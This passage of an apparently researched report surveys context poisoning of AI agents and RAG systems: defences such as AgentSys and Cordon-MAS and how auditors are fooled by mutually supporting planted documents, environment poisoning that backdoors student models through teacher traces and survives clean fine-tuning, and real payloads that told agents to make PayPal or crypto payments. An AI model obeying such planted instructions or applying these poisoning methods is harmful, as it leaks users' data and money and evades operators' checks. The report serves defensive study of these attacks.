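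Wen and colleagues removed parts of the system to see what each contributed. Isolating the workers without the other checks reduced attack success to 2.19%, but the agent completed only 56.1% of ordinary tasks. Cleaning every tool result reduced attack success further, to 0.18%, and lowered task completion to 50.9%.

Unlike CaMeL, AgentSys lets some untrusted text reach the model that makes decisions. A field meant for a name, for example, can contain an instruction. When an automated attacker repeatedly revised its payloads, its success rate rose to 2.06% overall and 6.94% in banking. These rates are low, but they apply only to the attacks tested, and others could succeed more often.

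### Cordon-MAS and false facts in a knowledge base

Neither CaMeL nor AgentSys is designed to judge whether a document is true. Yu, Xing and colleagues (2026), in *Cordon-MAS*, apply a similar separation to RAG and add a test of each claim. Their system has four parts:

- An extractor reads the retrieved documents and turns them into short claims, each with its source.
- An auditor compares the claims and rejects suspicious ones.
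- A gate decides whether the remaining claims are enough to answer the question.
- A synthesiser writes the answer from those claims and never sees the documents.

The auditor gives each claim c_i a risk score:

R(c_i) = I(c_i) × (1 − S(c_i))

I is the claim's influence, meaning how much the answer changes when the claim is removed. S is its support, the share of claims about the same subject in other documents that agree with it. The auditor rejects a claim if R is above 0.65.

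In the library example, suppose the false closing time has an influence of 0.9 and no other document supports it. Its risk is 0.9 × (1 − 0) = 0.9, so the auditor rejects it. But if the true closing time has the same influence and also appears in only one document, the auditor rejects it too. If half of the related claims supported the true time, its risk would be 0.45 and it would pass.

Yu and colleagues tested Cordon-MAS on five public collections, using a poisoning method that trains a model to write false passages that can survive a RAG system's processing. The table compares Cordon-MAS with RobustRAG, the best of the other defences tested.

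| System | Attack succeeds | Clean questions answered |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary RAG | 27.5% | 100% |
| RobustRAG | 14.3% | 100% |
| Cordon-MAS | 2.1% | 60% |

Cordon-MAS refused to answer 40% of clean questions, but ordinary RAG got many of these wrong. Yu and colleagues estimate that Cordon-MAS answered about 49% of all clean questions correctly, compared with 53% for ordinary RAG. Cordon-MAS cost 2.8 times as much as ordinary RAG and took 2.2 times as long.

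The 2.1% figure comes from five successes in 241 trials, and it is not stable. On SciFact, a collection of scientific claims, the rate ranged from 2.0% to 26.5% between runs with different random seeds (numbers that fix a program's random choices). An attacker can also exploit the auditor's test by planting several documents that support one another. In trials of this attack, 70.3% of the false claims passed the auditor and 63.3% got through the whole system. CorruptRAG, which presents the true answer as out of date, succeeded 26% of the time on SciFact when the attacker planted five documents.

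Yu and colleagues credit the separation for the system's success. They argue that a model cannot inspect suspicious text without being influenced by it. In a simplified form, a model's attention mechanism computes its internal value at position t as a weighted sum over earlier positions:

h_t = Σ α_(t,i) v_i

A warning in the prompt can reduce the weights α for suspicious text but cannot guarantee they are zero. When Yu and colleagues told a model to look for contradictions between documents, attack success fell only from 34% to 24%.

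However, their own experiments suggest that the auditor matters more than the separation. Without the auditor, attacks succeeded 41% of the time on average, even though the synthesiser never saw the documents. The complete system's attack success rate in that experiment was 6%, so the conditions may have differed from the main test. The result makes sense for false-fact poisoning, because a falsehood remains false when the extractor turns it into a short claim.

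### Whether the problem can be solved

In December 2025, the UK's National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC) published *Prompt injection is not SQL injection (it may be worse)*, by a technical director it identifies only as David C. The article warns against treating prompt injection as a new form of SQL injection, because David C thinks the comparison leads developers to expect a similar fix.

Parameterised queries prevent SQL injection by sending the command and the visitor's text to the database separately. A library's website might send its database the command "find books whose title is ___" and then the visitor's text to fill the blank. The database has already interpreted the command, so it treats whatever the visitor typed as a title. A language model has no such distinction between commands and data, so David C concludes that developers may never be able to prevent prompt injection as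 completely as SQL injection.

David C prefers to describe a language model as an "inherently confusable deputy". "Confused deputy" is the security term for a privileged program that acts for someone with fewer privileges, as Copilot did in EchoLeak. Programmers can fix an ordinary confused deputy, but he thinks the risk in a language model will remain. He advises developers to limit the damage with safeguards that don't rely on a model. One rule, from an online discussion between Willison and Baibhav Bista, is to reduce a model's privileges to those of whoever wrote the text it is processing. David C suggests a system that cannot tolerate the remaining risk may be a poor use of a language model.

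OpenAI also said in the same month that the problem may never be fully solved. Debenedetti and colleagues, who developed CaMeL, say in their paper that it does not solve prompt injection.

The more optimistic reply is that developers can give guarantees if they restrict what an agent does. In June 2025, eleven researchers from organisations including IBM, Google, Microsoft and ETH Zurich published a set of designs for such agents. Willison's *Design Patterns for Securing LLM Agents against Prompt Injections* (2025) quotes their description of the trade-off, which is that the designs restrict agents to "explicitly prevent them from solving arbitrary tasks". Willison calls CaMeL the first defence he has seen that claims strong guarantees, but he has a personal interest in it because it builds on his own idea.

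The two positions conflict less than they appear to, because David C's argument is about a model that reads instructions and data together, while CaMeL's guarantee is about the software around the models. CaMeL even works somewhat like a parameterised query, since it fixes the plan before outside data fills in the values. David C cites the CaMeL paper as one of the first major publications on preventing damage through design.

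The harder disagreement is over how much useful work an agent can do under the restrictions. They are well suited to a task like looking up an address and sending a file, where the user's request determines the steps. If the user asks the agent to deal with whatever has arrived in an inbox, the restrictions are poorly suited because the right steps depend on what strangers have written. The agent can then ask for approval at each step, follow the instructions in the messages and accept the risk, or refuse the task.

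David C fears that companies will build such agents before settling this question. SQL injection was known in the 1990s, but attacks peaked around 2010, after websites had come to depend on databases. Safer methods became the default only after years of data theft.

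## How the routes compare with each other and with training-time poisoning

A company's risk from planted text depends partly on what its agents read. The five routes differ in who can write to them, what brings the text into a model's context, and who can remove it.

| Route | Who can write to it | What brings the text into context | How long the text lasts | Whom it reaches | How to remove it |
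|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Knowledge base | Anyone who can add or edit a document in the collection | A search that ranks the passage among the best matches for a question | Until someone deletes or corrects the document | Every user who asks a matching question | Delete the document and its entries in the search index |
| Email | Anyone who knows the address | A search of the mailbox, or a request to summarise new mail | As long as the message stays in the mailbox | The mailbox's owner, and others if the agent forwards the text | Delete the message |
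| Web page | The site's owner, and anyone who can post or advertise there | An assistant that opens the page | Until the owner or a moderator takes it down | Anyone whose assistant opens the page | Only the site can delete it; others can block the page |
| PDF | The file's author | A reader who gives the file to a model | As long as copies circulate | Everyone who gives a copy to a model | Strip the hidden text, or turn the pages into images |
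| Memory | The assistant, after it reads an attacker's text; other users, if they share the memory | Loading at the start of a session, or a search | Until someone deletes the entry or it expires | The account's owner, or everyone who shares the memory | Delete the entry and everything the agent derived from it |

An attack can also pass through several routes. A PDF can arrive as an email attachment and end up in a knowledge base, and an assistant that reads it there may save a note about it to memory. Outsiders seldom write to memory directly, so a poisoned memory usually results from an attack that began with an email, a web page or a link.

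### Three conditions that every route shares

On every route, the attacker needs somewhere to write text, a way for that text to reach a model's context, and a model or surrounding system that lets the text affect its output or actions.

The hardest condition to meet depends on the route. Writing to a knowledge base is difficult if only a few employees can add documents. Sending an email is easy, but the attacker has to guess what the recipient will ask the model. An attacker can publish freely on the web but then has to get an agent to visit the page. Attacking through a manuscript is easier because the reviewer gives the file to the model and the task is predictable.

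For this reason, success rates from different routes are not comparable. PoisonedRAG reached 97% on Wikipedia questions with five planted texts already in the collection, and MemGhost reached 87.5% against GPT-5.4 with the email already in the inbox. Khodayari and colleagues measured 1.6% for injections that people had put on real websites without adapting them to the models in the test. Ranking the routes by these numbers would mostly reflect the advantages each study gave its attacker at the start.

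The last condition depends heavily on what the system is allowed to do. In Infosecurity Magazine's *Researchers Uncover 10 In-the-Wild Prompt Injection Payloads Targeting AI Agents*, Mayur Sewani of the security company Forcepoint says a browser assistant that can only summarise is low-risk, while one that can send email, run commands or make payments is a high-impact target. Dave Hayes of FusionAuth, which sells identity software, told the software-security company ReversingLabs that permissions can follow fixed rules even though a model's behaviour is probabilistic. If the agent's login gives access to only one record, a successful attack exposes that record and not the whole database.

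Help Net Security's *Prompt injection still drives most agentic AI security failures in production* (2026) describes Meta's "Agents Rule of Two", which is based on Willison's three elements: private data, untrusted content and a way to communicate with the outside. Under the rule, an agent working without human approval may have any two of them but not all three.

Memory makes this rule harder to apply. Suppose an agent reads a stranger's web page on Monday, with no access to private data, and saves a note. On Tuesday it opens the user's contracts and sends email but reads nothing from outside. Each session has only two of the elements, but on Tuesday the note puts the stranger's text in the same context as the contracts. To prevent this, a developer would have to count memory as untrusted content unless the software can show where each note came from.

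### Context poisoning beside training-time poisoning

| | Context poisoning | Training-time poisoning |
|---|---|---|
| Access | A place that a deployed system reads | Data that a developer will collect, the training process, or a model that others will build on |
| Delay | From seconds to whenever a user's request brings the text in | Usually months, until the developer trains and releases a model |
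| Number of texts | Often one | 250 documents for gibberish in pretraining; about half a million for an agent's harmful command |
| Reach | Users whose systems read the text | Every user of the model, though often only when a trigger appears |
| Persistence | As long as the text stays in its source, a memory or something derived from them | As long as anyone uses the weights or a model built on them |
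| Detection | Investigators can read the planted text if the operator kept the context | Ordinary tests miss a backdoor unless they include the trigger |
| Repair | Delete the text and everything derived from it | Retrain, train against the behaviour, or withdraw the model |
| Team responsible | Whoever runs the application and owns its documents | The model developer's data and training teams |

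A company that rents its model can remove a false document from its knowledge base within minutes of finding it, but only the supplier can retrain the model. The company's main remedy for poisoned weights is therefore to switch to another model. The supplier cannot correct a customer's knowledge base.

Detection is also less one-sided than the table suggests. A planted instruction may stand out in a log, but a false fact, such as a wrong closing time, looks normal.

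### What "temporary" leaves out

People often call context poisoning temporary, in contrast to poisoned weights. IT Pro's *What is memory poisoning and who is at risk?* similarly describes prompt injection as a threat only while a session is active. David Kasabji, of the security company Conscia, explains there that the effect typically disappears when the conversation ends.

The context is cleared when a session ends, but the poisoned text can remain at its source, where a later session may read it. A poisoned email stays in the mailbox after the chat closes, and the assistant can retrieve it again to answer a question the next week. Khodayari and colleagues checked web pages with injections against year-old copies where they could, and 65.8% of those copies also contained an injection.

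Text injected into memory can return even after its original source has gone, but later interactions rarely read the whole store. A poisoned entry can last for months and have little effect if nobody asks about its subject. In MemoryDojo, Graphiti stored the plain payload almost every time but returned it in only a third of later tasks. Invicti's *OWASP LLM Top 10 2026* (2026) therefore goes too far when it warns that an injection in persistent memory or a RAG collection taints every later interaction that reads from that store.

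A poisoned memory may remain after the provider replaces the model, because the notes normally belong to the user's account. A backdoor is stored in the model's weights, so replacing the model removes it unless the developer trains the new model on the same poisoned data or builds it from the old weights.

### What remains after deletion

Deleting a bad document repairs a knowledge base once the search index has dropped it too, but an agent may already have copied the document's contents elsewhere. Suppose the town's assistant reads a page that wrongly says the library closes at four. It saves the time in the memory it keeps for a resident and puts it in a newsletter, which the town adds to its knowledge base. When an employee deletes the original page, the saved memory and the newsletter remain, and either can supply the wrong answer.

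If D(x) stands for a text x and everything that derives from it, then

D(x) = {x} ∪ D(y_1) ∪ … ∪ D(y_n)

where y_1 … y_n are the items that an agent or a person made directly from x. A repair is complete only when it has removed or corrected everything in D(x) that repeats the falsehood. In one MemoryDojo test, deleting the original entry would have left poison in about 63% of the tasks that had retrieved any.

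If a developer has trained a model on one of the derived items, deleting files is no longer enough to remove the poisoning. Berry's speculation that marketing prompts could reach future models depends on this kind of training, and a more direct version of the route works in the laboratory.

### From an agent's context into a model's weights

Developers can teach an agent by fine-tuning it on demonstrations. Human demonstrations are expensive, so many developers now have a strong model, the teacher, carry out tasks, and train a smaller and cheaper model, the student, on the record. Each record, called a trace, lists what the teacher observed and what it did:

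τ = (o_1, a_1), (o_2, a_2), … , (o_T, a_T)

Fine-tuning changes the student's weights so that each action a_i becomes more likely after the observation o_i.

In *Malice in Agentland*, Boisvert, Puri and colleagues (2025) studied prompt injections that the teacher encounters while collecting these traces, an attack they call environment poisoning. The attacker controls a web page or tool that the teacher uses and needs no access to the training data. Planted instructions j turn an ordinary observation o into o′ = o + j. If the teacher follows the instructions and takes the harmful action a′, the pair (o′, a′) goes into the trace. The developer then trains the student to do the same.

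The researchers, from the software company ServiceNow and institutions in Quebec, tested this in two settings. In τ-Bench, an agent serves a shop's customers with a set of tools. The attacker controlled a tool that appeared to log information for compliance, and used its results to ask the agent to send the customer's details to an outside server. In WebArena, an agent uses a set of test websites, and the attacker planted hidden text in their pages.

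The WebArena traces also went through automated labeling and filtering. Hundreds of agents explored the sites, and every four steps another model inferred an agent's goal from a summary of its actions. A third model rated how well the trace fitted that goal, and the researchers kept only high-scoring traces.

They then gave each student new tasks with the same planted text in its context. An attack succeeded if the student sent data to the attacker's address.

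| | τ-Bench | WebArena |
|---|---|---|
| Student model | Qwen 2.5, 7 billion weights | Llama 3.1, 8 billion weights |
| Training samples | 4,000 | 54,000 |
| Poisoned samples | 200 (5%) | 1,242 (2.3%) |
| Attack succeeds before fine-tuning | 17% | 41% |
| Attack succeeds after fine-tuning | 100% | 91.65% |
| Tasks completed before fine-tuning | 22.6% | 0.6% |
| Tasks completed after fine-tuning | 43.8% | 16.3% |

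The experiment compared how the student responded to planted text in its context before and after fine-tuning. Before fine-tuning, this was ordinary prompt injection, which already worked some of the time. After fine-tuning, the student's weights were poisoned as well as its context, and it was far more likely to obey the planted text. The attacker still has to get that text into the deployed agent's context, which could happen if the agent visits the same page or uses the same tool as its teacher.

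Boisvert and colleagues conclude that an attacker can make models more vulnerable to prompt injection. These figures support that conclusion for the injection used in training, but they do not show whether the student model would follow one worded differently. Part of the rise in attack success may also have come from greater competence, since fine-tuning taught the students to do their assigned tasks. Before fine-tuning, a model that completed 0.6% of WebArena tasks may have failed to carry out some injected instructions because it could not use the tools well.

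The same paper also tested a backdoor without an explicit instruction. The researchers put the poisoned traces directly into the training data and used harmless-looking text as the trigger. In τ-Bench, 40 poisoned traces had no effect, 80 produced a success rate of 1%, and 100 produced 97%. In WebArena, the backdoor first appeared with 225 poisoned samples, and the success rate was 99.1% with 454.

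Boisvert and colleagues compare the 225 samples with Souly and colleagues' finding that a small number of documents is enough. But Souly and colleagues varied the size of the training set, while Boisvert and colleagues kept the clean data about the same size within each setting. Their results therefore can't show whether success depends on the number of poisoned samples or on their share of the data. The results are consistent with Hu and colleagues' findings on triggers. At a poison rate of 5%, a trigger in ordinary language succeeded 98.2% of the time, and a string of random codes of the same length succeeded 8.4% of the time.

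### Whether the developer would notice or remove it

The poisoned student model completed more tasks than before, so a developer who looked only at task performance would see an improvement. Adding reinforcement learning did not remove the backdoor. Boisvert and colleagues rewarded a backdoored τ-Bench model for completing 200 clean tasks. Over three rounds, its task success rose from 35.4% to 45.3%, while the attack's success rate stayed at almost 100%. The trigger never appeared in these tasks, so the model was never penalised for responding to it.

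Fine-tuning on clean examples was no more effective. After up to 5,000 examples, the attack success rate stayed above 90% in τ-Bench and at 100% in WebArena. The test was demanding because the starting models had trained on data that was 25% or 50% poison. The examples that worked better in Souly and colleagues' study trained the model directly against the planted behaviour, which requires knowing what that behaviour is.

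The team also had four guardrail models screen the traces from the environment-poisoning tests. The best result came from AprielGuard on WebArena, where it found 69.3% of the poisoned samples and raised no false alarms. That would leave

1,242 × (1 − 0.693) ≈ 381

poisoned samples, or 372 by the researchers' own count. They argue that this is still dangerous because it exceeds 225. But 225 was only the point at which the backdoor began to work at all, in an experiment with a different trigger, and they report no student trained on the filtered data. In τ-Bench, the most sensitive guardrail found 20.8% of the poisoned traces and wrongly flagged half of the clean ones. A detector that looks for backdoors in a model's weights flagged every poisoned task, along with at least 97% of the clean ones.

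An attacker with one obscure website would struggle to reach the shares of poison in these tests. If a teacher browses widely, the attacker needs many pages, a very popular one, or a tool that the teacher calls in a large share of its tasks. A developer can also reduce the risk by treating the teacher as an agent exposed to attack, for example by blocking requests to unknown addresses while collecting traces and discarding traces that attempt them. These measures would catch the leak tested here but not an instruction to misuse an approved service.

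### What OWASP's incident data measure

Laboratory results like these show what an attacker could do. The largest recent collection of evidence about actual attacks was gathered for OWASP's 2026 list of risks for language-model applications. ReversingLabs reports that the project collected 7,714 records from public vulnerability databases and a database of harm caused by AI. Of these, 6,639 (86%) had enough detail for the project's classifiers to sort them into categories.

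Earlier editions of the OWASP LLM Top 10 relied on practitioners' votes. The 2026 edition gave votes a weight of 75% and incident data 25%, according to Help Net Security's *OWASP 2026 LLM Top 10* (2026). Prompt injection again came first, but Infosecurity Magazine reports that it would not have made the top ten on incident data alone.

A simplified calculation shows how this can happen. Suppose each risk gets a score from 0 to 1 for votes, v, and another for incidents, d:

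score = 0.75v + 0.25d

With the best possible vote and no incidents, prompt injection would score 0.75. A risk with the highest possible incident score would need a vote score above 0.67 to overtake it. OWASP's actual method may be more complicated, but weights like these let a strong vote make up for almost any shortage of incidents. Prompt injection's first place therefore reflects what practitioners worry about. OWASP's project leads defend the weighting by arguing that one noisy year of data should not outweigh the judgment of the people who do the work.

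The records are an imperfect count of attacks because a vulnerability database lists flaws, many of them reported by researchers. EchoLeak, for example, has an entry, although nobody has reported a victim.

The count also depends on whether the classifiers sort incidents by cause or by result. A stolen file might count as sensitive information disclosure even if an injected instruction caused the theft. False-fact poisoning is especially easy to miss this way. Misinformation ranked near the top in the incident data, well above its place in the vote, but a record of a wrong answer may not show whether someone planted the falsehood. The list also splits context poisoning across several entries, so it has no single total for these attacks.

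Help Net Security describes prompt injection as the technique that ties together most of the incidents in another OWASP report, on agents, and notes that OWASP maps it to six of its ten categories of agent risk. The mapping doesn't necessarily contradict the low count, because it shows how many kinds of failure an injection can contribute to, not how often it does. Two of the article's main examples did not require a model to obey planted text. One was a backdoored version of the software package LiteLLM, which had nearly 47,000 downloads in three hours. The other was an email connector for agents whose author released fifteen clean versions before adding a line of code that stole data.

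### Why there are so few recorded incidents

OWASP attributes the shortage to a "defense effect". It argues that security teams fight prompt injection so hard that few successful attacks reach a public database, so the count understates the risk. Defences have improved, as Anthropic's tests of Opus 5 show. But the argument is hard to test with OWASP's own data, because OWASP treats a low count as support for ranking prompt injection first, and a high count would have supported that ranking too.

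Defences seem to be only part of the answer. Blocking an attack does not remove the planted text from the web, so a search for injections should still find failed attempts. Khodayari and colleagues found that at most 1.1% of the injections they collected tried to destroy or steal anything. The adaptive tests in *BrowseSafe++* also showed that many models remain easy to attack. Serious attempts on public pages therefore seem to have been rare, though some attackers may not have tried because they expected to fail. A search of web pages would also miss attacks sent by email.

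Attacks may also be under-reported. Kasabji points out in IT Pro that such an attack may involve no malware, stolen password or compromised account for ordinary security tools to find. ShadowLeak, for example, would have looked like a normal ChatGPT session to the victim's employer. A company that discovers a leak months later may no longer have the context that caused it. No one knows how many attacks go unnoticed.

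Criminals may also not need the method yet, because a stolen password works at once, while a planted memory may work weeks later or never. Kasabji says that attackers are not using memory poisoning widely and that most demonstrations come from security researchers.

### Signs of criminal interest in 2026

Some attackers have begun planting payloads on live web pages, and Forcepoint found ten in April 2026. One gave an agent complete instructions for a $5,000 PayPal transfer, which Sewani considers a working attack rather than a test. Others tried to delete files or obtain secret keys, and some only promoted a person or told the AI not to answer questions about the page. The coverage mentions no victim of the transfer.

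Forcepoint also saw the same templates on several domains and took this as a sign of organised tools, according to Help Net Security's *Indirect prompt injection is taking hold in the wild* (2026). Copying could also explain the repetition, since the researchers who hid requests for praise in their manuscripts used identical wording too. Forcepoint, like Google, found no sophisticated coordinated campaign.

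The security company Zscaler investigated a clearer attempt at theft. SC Media's *Malicious websites trick AI agents into crypto payments, context poisoning* describes a website that supposedly offered a Python library. Its pages were filled with search terms to rank higher, and they contained hidden instructions for AI agents to pay a small licence fee in cryptocurrency. Zscaler linked the person behind the site to ten code repositories for similar sites.

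In a closed test environment, Zscaler tried the page on an agent with a payment tool, using 26 models. The agent paid when it ran on four of them, which were two Llama models, Gemini 2.5 Pro and Gemini 3 Flash. The attempt was real and could have worked on some agents, but there is no sign in the attacker's wallet that it did. The wallet had received some payments, but none for the amount the site requested. Zscaler suspects that the attacker kept the fee to a few dollars to stay within an agent's spending limit and avoid fraud alerts.

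Criminals are also discussing the subject more. The security company Bitsight followed 16 criminal forums from February to August 2026 and found that mentions of AI agents, indirect prompt injection and the Model Context Protocol, a standard for connecting models to tools, rose by 67% (Help Net Security, *Stolen AI API keys are paying for hackers' autonomous scans*, 2026). *Cybercriminals Turn to Indirect Prompt Injection Attacks* (Underhill, 2026) reports that criminals are developing tools to target agents.

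That figure combines three subjects, so it cannot show how much of the growth concerned injection. All discussion of AI on the forums grew by 45% in the same period. Relative to that, the three subjects gained

1.67 / 1.45 ≈ 1.15

or about 15%. Jailbreaking, in which users get a model to ignore its own safety rules, remained the most popular AI topic and grew by about three quarters.

The rest of Bitsight's findings fit the idea that criminals have easier options. One seller offers a hacking tool that uses stolen keys to run on commercial AI services, so the keys' owners pay the bill. Forum members also study FakeGit, a campaign that used about 7,600 fraudulent code repositories to spread malware. More than 800 of these posed as add-ons for AI agents, and installing one could infect a developer's computer even if no model followed planted text.
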